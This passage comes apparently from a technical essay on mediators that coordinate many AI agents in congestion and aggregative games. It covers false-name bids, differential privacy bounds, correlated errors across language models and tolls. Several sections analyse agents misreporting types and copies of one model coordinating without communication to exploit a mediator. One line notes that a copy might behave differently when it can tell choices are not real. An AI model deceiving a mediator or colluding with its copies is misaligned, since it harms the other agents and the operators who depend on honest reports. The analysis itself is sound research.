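An owner can pretend to have many agents. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied this kind of cheating in auctions, where one bidder submits several bids under different e-mail addresses. In their example, bidder 1 values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, while bidder 2 wants only the pair and values it at 12. The auction uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of its presence. This makes honest bidding optimal when each bidder has one name. Under one name, bidder 1 wins both goods and pays 12. If it bids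 for each good under a separate name, it still wins both but pays 5 for each, or 10 in total.

They also prove that no auction of this kind can always give the goods to those who value them most while making it optimal to bid honestly under one name.

False names are even easier to use with a weak mediator, because it charges nothing and nobody has to follow its suggestions. Suppose the owner of one flexible agent in the two-service example registers 150 invented agents that can use only A. The mediator counts 1,050 agents and plans for 700 on A and 350 on B. Since 150 of the agents on A don't exist, the real loads are 550 and 350, with delays of 0.306 and 0.389. The owner sends its real agent to A, where the delay is 0.028 lower than in the honest outcome.

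Joint differential privacy treats "no report" as a possible report, so inventing an agent counts as changing one report. An owner that lies about its real agent and invents k − 1 others has therefore changed k reports, and the group bound above applies. If the invented agents never use any facility, the term (k − 1)λ drops out.

The advice to honest agents also gets worse. The mediator has computed an equilibrium that includes k − 1 agents who never turn up. Each absence can change the payoff from an agent's suggested action by up to λ, and the payoff from an alternative by as much. An honest agent may therefore gain up to η + 2(k − 1)λ by disobeying. In the example, every flexible agent the mediator sent to B could save 0.083 by switching to A.

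### Why a vote that resists fleets can fail against false names

Take the noisy vote between two data formats again, with 500 agents who prefer A, 400 who prefer B and ε = 0.1. A fleet of real agents that prefer B can't improve B's chances by lying, because they are already voting for B. Invented agents can:

| Invented votes for B | Probability that everyone goes to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
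| 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 99.3% |

The noise protects the vote well against ten false names but not against a hundred. Yokoo and colleagues point out that a mechanism can resist groups without resisting false names, or false names without resisting groups.

A voting rule that fully resists false names has to ignore most of what voters want. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes the best such rule for two options. The rule picks an option if every vote is for it, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. With 100 votes for A and one for B, each option wins half the time. An operator who wants the mediator to respond to the agents' preferences will usually need to check who the agents are.

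### What agent identifiers would verify

The older defences don't suit AI agents well. Conitzer and Yokoo note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out programs, stop automatic mass registration but not a person who registers several names by hand. A mediator for AI agents can't use them because its legitimate users are programs. A limit on registrations per network address has to be generous because many users may share one address. The same would be true of agents that run in one data centre.

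Newer proposals would tie each agent to an owner:

- *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes "identity binding", which authenticates a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions without necessarily making the identity public. Separate certificates would give assurance about an agent's behaviour and properties, and an agent ID would hold such information.
- *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a blockchain registry in which a user first passes an identity check and then registers agents under that identity. This would show which registered user owns an agent.
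- *AI Identity* (2026) surveys standards that mostly treat agents as pieces of running software. Some credentials also link the software to a person or organisation, so that an auditor can trace an action back to its owner. They don't predict what the agent will do, and the survey notes that the same prompt can lead to different actions.
- *TessIndex* (2026) would give each agent a record in a database and a token on a blockchain, bind it to an accountable owner, and allow owners to group agents into projects.

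If an operator could identify owners, it could cap the number of agents per owner and set ε for that cap. It may not have to check everyone. *Limited Verification of Identities* (Conitzer, 2007) studies protocols that check only whether certain reports came from different agents and discard some if they didn't. It shows when such partial checks remove the incentive to use false names.

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't make a weak mediator strong, because the owner's passport doesn't show which services the agent can use. A certificate might list those services if someone kept it up to date. A link to a legal identity also wouldn't show that two companies have the same parent or have agreed to act together. The group bound still applies to their agents, because k counts the agents that deviate together, whoever owns them.

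### Different owners, one model

Even when every agent is real and has its own owner, many may run on the same language model. Good behaviour can still be an approximate equilibrium, because each owner decides alone and the single-agent theorem holds whatever software the agents run on. But the theorem doesn't cover a flaw in the model that makes thousands of agents deviate together.

Suppose 300 of the 600 flexible agents run on one model, and the mediator advises 100 of them to use B. The model is biased toward A because A is better known, so all 100 go to A instead. A then carries 700 agents and B carries 200. Each of the 100 agents has a delay of 0.389, compared with 0.333 if they had all followed the advice. If just one had switched, its delay would have risen by only 0.0006. At an equilibrium, agents are often nearly indifferent between their options, so even a slight shared bias can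 move many of them.

False reports have a different effect. If the model overlooks some users' accounts with B, it will report those users' flexible agents as tied to A. The mediator can compensate by sending more of the remaining flexible agents to B, and the loads stay at 600 and 300 as long as no more than 400 flexible agents make the mistake. If 500 make it, only 100 are left to send to B, and the loads are again 700 and 200.

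Whether errors are independent can matter more than how common they are. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of misreporting. If the errors are independent, the number of false reports will almost always be between 70 and 130. If one shared fault causes them all, there will usually be no false reports, but one time in a hundred all 10,000 reports will be false.

### How similar the models are

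*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates these two kinds of error on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Answers from agents running on the same model scatter independently around that model's average, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the average errors of different models correlate at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme values. Random variation between copies therefore cancels out in a large group, but the shared bias remains even if the agents use several models.

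Other measurements also show strong correlations between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the other, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

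Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems. Such rare joint failures still matter most to a mediator, because they are the ones that shift the loads.

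*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.90 within one cluster, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. The forecasting study found a correlation of 0.74 between the same two model families, so similarity on one kind of task may not carry over to another. None of these studies measured reports to a mediator, so an operator would have to test for shared errors on the actual reporting task.

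Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured choices instead of errors, which is closer to a congestion game. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name, for example, a city or a colour. Some simply had to answer, some earned a reward for matching another participant, and some earned one for differing. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer:

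| Task | Two people | Two copies of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Name anything | 14% | 58% |
| Try to match | 31% | 72% |
| Try to differ | 4% | 27% |

Pairs of different models also agreed more often than people did, 36% of the time when they had no reason to match or differ. When trying to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 agreed 93% of the time. Agreement fell when the models first listed many possible answers and then picked one at random. The experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at differing.

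In a congestion game, agents often need to spread out, which the copies found hard. Identical agents with identical information cannot decide which of them should go to B unless they can randomize. A mediator solves this by sending them different suggestions. Agents that share a model may therefore need a mediator more than independent agents do, even though they are also more likely to all ignore or mislead it together.

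### Whether copies choose together

In the cases so far, agents that share a model act alike by accident. But a copy might also take the similarity into account when it decides what to do. If thousands of copies face the same choice and reason in the same way, one of them might conclude that the others will decide as it does. It would then compare what happens if all the copies lie with what happens if they are all honest, instead of considering what it could gain by lying alone. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality" in the 1980s.

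Such reasoning could support good behaviour. An agent that could gain slightly by lying alone may decide not to, because the advice would become useless if every copy lied. But the same reasoning could also lead copies with different owners to act as a fleet. Suppose the 90 agents in the first example belong to 90 users and run on one model. Each copy could claim to be tied to B and then go to A with probability one third. If they all did this, each would expect a delay of about 0.317 instead of 0.333, nearly the same saving as the firm's, without communicating.

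The usual reply is that one copy's choice doesn't cause the others' choices, so each copy should choose the best action given what it expects the others to do. If it expects them to be honest, the single-agent theorem limits its gain to η′, as before. On this view, the similarity between copies is only evidence about what the others will do. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational agent should act on such evidence.

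A more practical objection is that copies have different users, instructions and types, and their outputs are partly random. Even when Ballestero and colleagues rewarded matching, two copies gave different answers 28% of the time. Copies might agree more often on whether to lie, since that choice has fewer options than naming a city. In the same study, telling models that they faced an identical copy noticeably changed their written reasoning about the other player but had little effect on the results. This suggests that the tested models made little practical use of the idea, though the tasks didn't involve lying.

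The dispute matters less for decisions a developer makes in training. If a company trains a model to pursue every small gain, the training causally affects all the copies at once, whether or not they reason about one another. For the group bound, k is then the number of copies in the game that respond to the training in the same way, even if each has a different owner.

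## Which games and which objectives the result covers

An AI agent's instructions can contain almost any objective, but the guarantee for P-BR covers only some objectives. The guarantee depends on each agent's objective and on whether the mediator has a type that describes it.

### What the proof assumes

Kearns and colleagues place no limit on the number of types, and their bounds can be informative even when there are far more possible types than agents. But Kearns and colleagues assume private values, so other agents' types can't directly affect an agent's payoff. P-BR also requires payoffs to have the congestion form.

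A congestion game can include a fixed dislike of one facility, as in the example of the two data formats. Monderer and Shapley showed that any game with a potential function like Φ can be rewritten as a congestion game. However, the number of actions in the rewritten game can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so P-BR is useful only when the game has a short description as a congestion game.

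The result doesn't cover games with strict deadlines. Suppose a job on service A is worthless if the delay exceeds 0.3335. With 600 agents on A the delay is 0.3333, and one more agent raises it to 0.3339, which cuts the payoff from 1 to 0. Because one agent can have this much effect, the game is not large, however many agents play. If the payoff falls gradually around the deadline, the game can be large again, but it still lacks the congestion form unless all agents on A have the same deadline.

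### Four agents with different aims

Consider four flexible agents in the two-service example:

| What the agent wants or knows | Private values | Congestion form | Large game |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants a low delay for itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It also wants a high delay for one rival | Yes | No | No |
| It wants a low average delay for everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| It wants a low delay and knows that A is failing | No | Yes | Yes |

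The first agent meets every assumption, so the theorem applies to it directly.

The second agent cares which service its rival uses, not only how many agents use each one. If the rival moves from an empty service to a crowded one, the second agent's payoff can change by almost 1, so the game isn't large. The types an agent can report to the mediator also don't include spite, so the second agent can honestly report only that it can use either service.

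Even so, it can do little harm. If everyone else behaves well, nothing it reports or does can raise the rival's expected cost by more than

$$\lambda + U(e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta)$$

This bound follows from the same steps as the theorem, though the 2015 paper doesn't state it. The first term covers the agent's own action, and the second covers the effect of its report on the other agents' suggestions. With U = 1, ε = 0.05 and λ = δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.053. If the agent's payoff is the rival's delay minus its own delay, it can gain at most η′ plus 0.053 by deviating, so good behaviour is still nearly optimal. This stops being true if the agent cares a hundred times more about the rival's delay than about its own.

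The third agent has little to gain from lying if it cares about the average delay, because one report barely changes what the others do. In this example it also has no reason to reject the advice, since the split of 600 and 300 happens to minimise the average delay. But if an agent cares about the total delay of 900 agents, its payoffs range over 900 units instead of one, and a possible gain of 0.072 becomes 65.

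Such an agent may well lie. In the noisy vote between two data formats, suppose 500 agents prefer A and 400 prefer B. If one of the 400 votes for A, A's chance of winning rises by 0.0006. The voter loses 0.00013 on average, but the others gain 0.013 in total, about a hundred times as much. The lie is helpful here, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect honest reports from agents that put the total ahead of their own outcome.

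The fourth agent's report contains a fact that matters to everyone. Suppose A has failed and everyone who uses it suffers a loss of 1. All the flexible agents should then go to B. If only this agent knows about the failure, its report has to change most of the other agents' suggestions, which joint differential privacy forbids. To be right with probability 0.99 whether or not A has failed, a mediator with δ = 0.01 would need

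$$0.99 \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0.01 + 0.01$$

so ε would have to be at least 4.6. The bound on the gain from lying would then be more than four times the largest possible gain.

If the mediator trusted a single report of this kind, an agent could falsely report that A had failed, send the other 599 flexible agents to B, and use A with a delay of 0.11 instead of 0.33.

News that many agents have is easier to use. If 100 agents have tried A and 95 of them report a failure, a noisy vote with ε = 0.1 reaches the right conclusion 98.9% of the time. But each agent has almost no incentive to check carefully, because its report hardly affects the result. It is probably better for the operator to monitor the services itself and update the loss functions, so that agents only have to report facts about themselves.

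### Games in which only totals matter

Cummings and colleagues drop the congestion form and assume instead that an agent's payoff depends on its own action and on d totals. In these aggregative games, the totals are

$$S_k(a) = \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i^k(a_i), \qquad k = 1, \dots, d$$

where f_i^k(a_i) is agent i's contribution to total k and lies between −1 and 1. The number γ therefore controls how much one agent can affect any total. Agent i's payoff has the form u(τ_i, a_i, S(a)), and it can be a different non-linear function for every type. The main restriction is that if no total changes by more than x, no payoff changes by more than x.

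When the totals are the share of agents on each service, the result covers the agent that wants a low average delay, once its payoff is scaled down. It also covers agents that mind waiting on A more than on B, and agents whose payoff falls gradually around a deadline. Agents can have different weights, so one that sends 50 requests can count 50 times as much as one that sends a single request. The spiteful agent is still excluded, because totals don't show where its rival is.

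Without privacy, the mediator would find an equilibrium by guessing the totals and checking each guess:

1. It lays a grid over the possible values of the d totals.
2. For each point on the grid, it works out which actions each agent would find nearly best if the totals had those values.
3. It solves a linear program to see whether the agents could randomize among these actions so that the expected totals match the guess.
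4. It picks a guess that passes and draws each agent's action from the resulting probabilities.

Suppose the mediator guesses that half the agents use each service. The delays would be 0.25 on A and 0.5 on B, so all the flexible agents would prefer A and its share would be 89% rather than the guessed 50%. If the mediator guesses that two thirds use A and one third use B, the delays are equal and the flexible agents are willing to randomize. Sending each of them to A with probability 2/3 gives the guessed shares on average. The random draw typically misses the target by about 12 agents, so the two delays differ by 0.02. With a million agents, they would differ by only about 0.0006.

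The private version adds noise both when choosing a guess and when solving the linear program. The mediator chooses a guess by comparing each candidate with a noisy threshold and revealing only the first one that passes. The error grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it is only proportional to d even though the grid is exponentially large in d. The mediator solves the linear program by simulating agents that adjust their own probabilities over many rounds. In each round, it uses the exponential mechanism to pick a total that is far from its target, and the simulated agents shift towards actions that bring that total closer to the target. The chosen guess and the sequence of picked totals are the message in the billboard lemma.

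When γ is 1/n and d is fixed, the linear program adds an error of about 1/√(nε). Setting this equal to ε gives ε ≈ n^{−1/3}, and the full bound is

$$\eta' = O\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{n^{1/3}} \cdot \text{polylog}(n, k, d)\right)$$

where k is now the number of actions and polylog stands for powers of logarithms. Apart from logarithms, halving this bound takes 8 times as many agents, compared with 16 for P-BR. The constants are worse, though. With two totals, two actions and β = δ = 0.01, the constants in the published algorithm bring the bound below 2, the full range of payoffs in this model, only when there are more than a billion agents.

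The running time is also a serious limit, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of totals. With 100 possible values per total, there are 10,000 guesses for two totals and 10^100 for fifty. The best method Cummings and colleagues knew for anonymous games, in which payoffs depend only on how many agents take each action, has the same exponential growth even without privacy. P-BR avoids this growth with fifty services, but it requires the congestion form.

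### When one total is enough

Cummings and colleagues have a simpler and more accurate method for games with a single total. Its bound is about √γ, or 1/√n when γ is 1/n. The two-service example has a single total because the share of agents on A determines the share on B.

Suppose the mediator tries shares in steps of 0.01. If it guesses 0.66, the delay is 0.33 on A and 0.34 on B, so all the flexible agents choose A and the true share is 0.89, which is too high. If it guesses 0.67, the delays are 0.335 and 0.33, so they all choose B and the share is 0.22, which is too low. The mediator therefore starts with all the flexible agents on B and moves them to A one at a time. Each move changes the share by only 1/900, so the share must come very close to 0.67 at some point. The flexible agents are then almost indifferent between the services. The private version uses noisy tests to find the crossing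 and decide when to stop.

### A market with d goods

Cummings and colleagues apply their main result to a market in which, for each good, an agent can buy one unit, sell one unit, or do neither. For example, an AI agent might trade contracts for processor time, storage and bandwidth. Its type is the value it places on every combination, so it may want processor time only together with storage, or either of two contracts but not both.

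A market maker sets the price of each good from the imbalance I, the number of buyers minus the number of sellers:

$$q(I) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{I}{w}$$

The price stays between 0 and 1. The width w determines how gradually the price responds, and one agent can change it by at most 1/w. The d totals are the imbalances divided by w.

A larger w makes honesty safer but costs the market maker more. If there are I more buyers than sellers, it sells I units at price q and may have to pay up to 1 for each. Its loss is at most I(1/2 − I/w), which is largest when I = w/4 and then equals w/16. The bound on the gain from lying is, apart from logarithms,

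$$\sqrt{d}\left(\left(\frac{n}{w^2}\right)^{1/3} + \left(\frac{n}{w^2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a million agents and w = 10,000, the expression in brackets is 0.32 and the market maker can lose up to 625 per good. With w = 100,000, the expression falls to 0.06 but the possible loss rises to 6,250. w has to grow faster than √n but slower than n for both the gain from lying and the loss per agent to shrink to zero as the market grows.

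### All large games, if types are verifiable

For large games with no further structure, Kearns and colleagues construct only a strong mediator, which computes a correlated equilibrium. It simulates agents that learn from repeated play. Each simulated agent starts by choosing among its k actions with equal probability. In every round, the mediator calculates how well each action would do against the other agents' current probabilities, adds noise to the result, and uses the noisy result to update the agent's probabilities.

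The update rule is a "no-regret" algorithm, which means that over many rounds, an agent using it could have gained almost nothing by replacing every use of one action with another. This is nearly the definition of a correlated equilibrium, so the mediator can pick one round at random for everybody and draw each agent's suggestion from that agent's probabilities in that round.

Largeness keeps the noise small because one agent's behaviour can change another's payoff by at most λ. A longer simulation produces more numbers to protect, so each needs more noise, but the noise also averages out over more rounds. These two effects cancel. The remaining error is about λk√n/ε, and balancing it against ε when λ is 1/n gives

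$$\eta' = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\sqrt{k \log n}}{n^{1/4}}\right)$$

This mediator is a poor choice when agents combine facilities, because its bound grows with k, the number of actions. An agent that needs any two of 50 services has 1,225 possible actions, so the bound stays above 1 until there are about 1.5 million agents, even ignoring the logarithmic factors. Kearns and colleagues also describe a mediator whose bound depends less on k, but it takes far too long to run.

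The table compares the four results when one agent's influence is of order 1/n, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Games | Mediator | Equilibrium computed | Bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion games with m facilities | Weak | Nash | m^{3/4}/n^{1/4} |
| Aggregative games with d totals | Weak | Nash | √d/n^{1/3} |
| Games with one total | Weak | Nash | 1/√n |
| All large games with k actions | Strong | Correlated | √k/n^{1/4} |

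### What verifying a type could mean for an AI agent

Kearns and colleagues give two examples of verifiable types. A financial firm may face legal penalties for misrepresenting itself, and an organ exchange can test blood types. Kearns and colleagues also allow for a mediator that checks reports and punishes liars, which is more power than a strong mediator needs.

For an AI agent, facts about access are the easiest to check. A service can confirm that the agent has an account, and a payment provider can confirm its budget. In a congestion game, the mediator may need only these facts.

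In a general large game, the mediator would also have to verify how the agent values outcomes. It could ask the company that hosts the agent to certify its instructions, but a prompt such as "finish soon without spending too much" doesn't specify a payoff function. The mediator could instead run a copy of the agent on many hypothetical cases and infer its preferences, but the copy might behave differently if it could tell that the choices weren't real. Verification is therefore harder in general large games, where the theory requires it, than in congestion games, where a weak mediator doesn't need it.

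### Whether every large game has a weak mediator

Kearns and colleagues left open in 2015 whether weak mediators exist for all large games, and the question still appears to be open. The equilibria themselves do exist. Yaron Azrieli and Eran Shmaya proved that every large game has an η-approximate Nash equilibrium in definite actions whenever

$$\eta \ge \lambda\sqrt{8n\log(2kn)}$$

For a million agents with two actions each and λ = 1/n, this is about 0.011. Their proof draws actions at random from an equilibrium in probabilities and shows that some draw must work, but it gives no fast way to find a draw that works.

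*PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (Goldberg and Katzman, 2022) shows that finding a pure approximate Nash equilibrium can be hard even in a simple class of large games, where each agent's payoff is the sum of separate effects from every other agent. For suitable values of η and λ, the problem is as hard as any in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no fast general method is known. An efficient mediator that computes Nash equilibria in every large game is therefore unlikely. But this doesn't settle whether a mediator exists at all, because it could be slow.

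Unlimited computing time doesn't obviously solve the problem either. Suppose a mediator scores every possible list of actions by the share of agents that are nearly satisfied with it, then uses the exponential mechanism to draw a list, favoring high scores. One agent's report changes a score by at most 1/n, but n agents with two actions each have 2^n possible lists. The standard error bound is then about 1.4/ε, which exceeds the whole range of scores unless ε is above 1.4. A better private method might exist, and Cummings and colleagues point out that a weak mediator need not use differential privacy at all.

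### Strategy-proofness in the large

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes another test of honesty for markets with many participants. A mechanism passes if telling the truth is best for an agent that treats prices, or similar statistics, as unaffected by its own report. The most an agent can gain by lying must fall below any chosen small amount once the market is large enough. The test averages over the other agents' reports, drawn independently from the same distribution, and the mechanism must pass for every distribution that gives each possible report some probability.

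An ex-post equilibrium is more demanding because it must hold for every list of types, including very unlikely ones. An example is the mediator that chose between two data formats based on whether a count was odd or even. If the other 899 reports are independent draws, the count is almost equally likely to be odd or even. An agent that dislikes B then has an expected cost of 0.1 whether it lies or not, so the rule passes Azevedo and Budish's test. But an agent that knows the other reports can gain 0.2 by lying.

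Designers of auctions and assignment systems usually assume that the mechanism can enforce its outcome, while a weak mediator has to allow for agents who disobey it. According to Cummings and colleagues, Azevedo and Budish's general results, in an earlier version of the paper, require a smoothness condition and more agents than there are actions or types. The result for aggregative games allows infinitely many types, and the number of agents only has to be large compared with the logarithm of the number of actions.

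The assumption that reports are independent may be the weakest one for AI agents. If most of the other agents run on the same model and have similar instructions, an agent on that model may be able to predict their reports, and therefore whether the count will be odd or even.

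## What advice alone cannot achieve

Even if every agent reports honestly and follows the advice it gets, the outcome can be bad for all of them. A weak mediator can only suggest actions that agents have little reason to reject, so its suggestions must be close to an equilibrium. This limit does no harm in the example with 900 agents and two services, because the equilibrium also has the lowest average delay. In some other games, every equilibrium is worse for everyone than some arrangement that advice can't sustain.

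### A shortcut that slows everyone down

The mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968 that a new road can slow down all the traffic in a network. The same can happen with data. Suppose 1,000 agents each send a file from S to T, either through relay P or through relay Q:

| Connection | Delay with y users |
|---|---|
| S to P | y/1250 |
| P to T | 0.9 |
| S to Q | 0.9 |
| Q to T | y/1250 |

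In equilibrium, 500 agents use each relay and every agent has a delay of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. The network's operator then adds an instant link from P to Q. The connections from S to P and from Q to T never take longer than 0.8, even with all 1,000 agents on them, while each of the other two always takes 0.9. The fastest route for each agent is therefore S to P to Q to T, whatever the others do. When all the agents take it, each has a delay of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

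If a mediator advised everyone to ignore the link and split evenly as before, an agent that used the link while the others obeyed would cut its delay from 1.3 to about 0.8. The arrangement with the lowest average delay, 1.294, sends 125 agents across the link and splits the rest between the old routes, but it fails for the same reason.

Because the guarantee is only approximate, a mediator can lower the average slightly. If agents ignored any saving below 0.2, the mediator could keep 125 agents on each of the old routes and bring the average down to 1.45. This relies on 250 agents each passing up a saving of almost 0.2.

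### Why no suggestion to cooperate survives

The prisoner's dilemma is the starkest case. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

Suppose that, with probability q, a mediator advises a player to cooperate. The player can gain q on average by defecting whenever it hears this advice. In an η-approximate correlated equilibrium, q is therefore at most η, and in an exact one, the mediator never advises cooperation.

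Advice alone can fail to produce cooperation even when there are many agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each have one unit that they can keep or contribute to a common pool, and the pool grows by half before all the agents share it equally. If everyone contributes, each gets 1.5. But a contributor gets back only 0.0015 of its own unit, so each agent prefers to keep it, and everyone ends up with 1. The aggregative-game method applies because the game is large (one agent's choice changes another's payoff by only 0.0015) and payoffs depend on a single total. But any accurate mediator would still have to advise the agents to keep their units.

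### How bad an equilibrium can be

The price of anarchy is the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss any arrangement could achieve. Rogers and Roth cite a bound of 5/2 for congestion games with linear losses. This bound also holds for correlated equilibria and, up to a vanishing error, for approximate ones.

A short calculation shows what this means for the mediator. Let y_e be the number of users of facility e when everyone follows the advice, and z_e the number in the cheapest arrangement. If the advice is an η-approximate Nash equilibrium, no agent could save more than η by switching alone to its action in the cheapest arrangement. Adding this up over all n agents gives

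$$C \le \sum_e z_e\,\ell_e(y_e + 1) + n\eta$$

where C is the total cost under the advice. For whole numbers y and z,

$$z(y+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}z^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}y^2$$

so if losses are linear and never fall with load, C is at most 5/3 of the lowest possible total C*, plus C/3, plus nη. Rearranging and dividing by n gives

$$\frac{C}{n} \le \frac{5}{2}\cdot\frac{C^*}{n} + \frac{3}{2}\eta$$

The average cost is therefore at most two and a half times the lowest possible average, plus 1.5η. If the lowest possible average is close to zero, the error term dominates and the bound is not very informative.

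The factor of 5/2 has to cover games with only a few agents. In a large game, one extra user adds at most σ to a loss, so ℓ(y + 1) is at most ℓ(y) + σ. Using the inequality zy ≤ z² + y²/4 then gives a better bound:

$$\frac{C}{n} \le \frac{4}{3}\left(\frac{C^*}{n} + \lambda + \eta\right)$$

As λ and η shrink, good advice leads to an outcome at most a third worse than the best arrangement. In the network with the link, the outcome is 24% worse.

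Linear losses are essential here. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* that the price of anarchy has no upper limit when losses can be arbitrary convex functions. Suppose 1,000 agents choose between service A, whose delay is (y/1000)^20 when y agents use it, and service B, whose delay is always 1. Like many computing services, A is fast until it is nearly full. In equilibrium, at least 999 agents use A, and the delay is about 1. Moving 141 agents to B would cut the delay on A to 0.05 and the average delay to 0.18. But each of those 141 agents could cut its own delay by about 0.95 by returning to A, so they would not follow advice to stay on B.

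Without the mediator, when agents know only their own types and rely on a prior, the price of anarchy can be unbounded if the types are correlated, even with linear losses. Rogers and Roth credit this result to Tim Roughgarden. The mediator's advice is an approximate Nash equilibrium for the agents' actual types, so the bound for known types still applies. This matters for AI agents, whose types may well be correlated because many users give similar instructions after the same event.

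### Choosing a better equilibrium

If a game has several equilibria, a mediator could at least try to suggest a good one, but P-BR has no step for doing so. The equilibrium it reaches depends on the arbitrary actions from which its simulated agents start. In the example of the two data formats, if all the simulated agents start on A, they stay there even if most of them dislike A.

Finding a better equilibrium can be very hard in general games. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) explicitly treats this as a problem that a mediator faces. It proves that, for games with many players and a short description, it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one. An efficient algorithm can find some equilibrium, but unless P = NP, it can't guarantee that the equilibrium is any better than the worst.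 The hardness result also holds for approximate equilibria, for games with a potential function, and when the best equilibrium is far better than the worst.

Their proof starts with a game in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any list of actions reaches a total payoff of V. They change the payoffs so that all players share the total equally, and give each player one extra action, "quit":

1. If nobody quits, each of the n players gets an equal share of the total.
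2. If exactly one player quits, it gets V/n and the others get nothing.
3. If several players quit, each of them gets a small fixed amount and the others get nothing.

Everyone quitting is the worst equilibrium. In any better equilibrium, the players must sometimes all stay in, which they will do only if each receives at least V/n. A better equilibrium therefore exists only if the original game can reach V, so an efficient way to find one would solve the hard problem.

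This game is not large, because one player that quits can wipe out everyone else's payoff. So the result doesn't show that good equilibria are hard to find in large congestion games. For aggregative games, Barman and Ligett also give an efficient algorithm that finds an approximate correlated equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff. It takes the players' payoffs as known, so it doesn't deal with players who lie about them.

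Cummings and colleagues do deal with lying. Their weak mediator for aggregative games was the first that could optimise an objective while choosing an equilibrium. The objective must be linear, meaning it adds up one number per agent that depends only on that agent's own action. The number of agents using a format they dislike is linear, so the mediator can pick the format that fewer agents dislike. Total energy use is also linear if each service needs a fixed amount per job. Total delay is not linear, because each agent's delay depends on how many others use the same service. The mediator comes within η of the best value, and η also bounds the gain from lying.

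This mediator has no more power over the agents than any other weak mediator. It can only choose among approximate equilibria, so it can't help when they are all bad. In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues give an example with two jobs and two machines. When a machine has x jobs, each job's delay is x on the left machine and slightly more than 2x on the right one. No correlated equilibrium puts a job on the right machine, so both jobs go left, for a total delay of 4. Splitting them would reduce the total to just over 3.

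### Tolls based on reported demand

Tolls change the game itself. The classical approach is to charge each user of a facility for the extra delay it causes the others. With y users, this marginal-cost toll is

$$\tau_e(y) = (y-1)\bigl(\ell_e(y) - \ell_e(y-1)\bigr)$$

It works because of what it does to the potential function Φ, which adds up the loss with one user, with two users, and so on. With the toll included, the terms for one facility become

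$$\sum_{k=1}^{y}\bigl[k\,\ell_e(k) - (k-1)\,\ell_e(k-1)\bigr] = y\,\ell_e(y)$$

because everything else cancels. The right-hand side is the total delay on the facility. An agent that moves to reduce its own cost, including tolls, therefore reduces the total delay by the same amount, and the arrangement with the lowest total delay is a Nash equilibrium.

In the network with the link, the arrangement with the lowest average delay puts about 562 agents on each of the two congested connections, and the toll on each connection is about 0.45. An agent that uses the link has a delay of 0.9 and pays two tolls, for a total of 1.8. An agent on either old route has a delay of 1.35 and pays one toll, which also adds up to 1.8. No agent gains by switching, and the average delay falls from 1.6 to 1.294.

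To set the right tolls, however, the operator has to know the demand, and agents may lie about it to lower the toll on their own route. Rogers and colleagues solve this with a weak mediator that asks agents for their starting points and destinations, then announces a toll for each road and suggests a route to each agent. Every user of a road pays the same toll. The mediator works in three stages:

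1. It computes routes with nearly the lowest total delay, under joint differential privacy.
2. It adds noise to the number of users on each road and calculates fixed tolls from the noisy numbers. Everyone sees the same tolls, so these have to satisfy ordinary differential privacy.
3. It finds the agents that could still save a lot by switching and moves them to their best routes. There are few of them, so the others' delays hardly change.

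If losses are convex, never fall with load, and change by order 1/n with each extra user, an agent can gain at most about m^{3/2}/n^{1/5} by deviating, and the average delay is within about m/n^{1/5} of the lowest possible. (Rogers and colleagues allow delays of up to n, so these are their bounds divided by n.) Ignoring logarithms, halving either bound takes 32 times as many agents, compared with 16 times for P-BR. For the network with the link, m is 5, so with a million agents the second bound is 0.32 even without its constants and logarithms. The tolls could save at most 0.31, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement with that many agents, though the mediator might do better than its bound.

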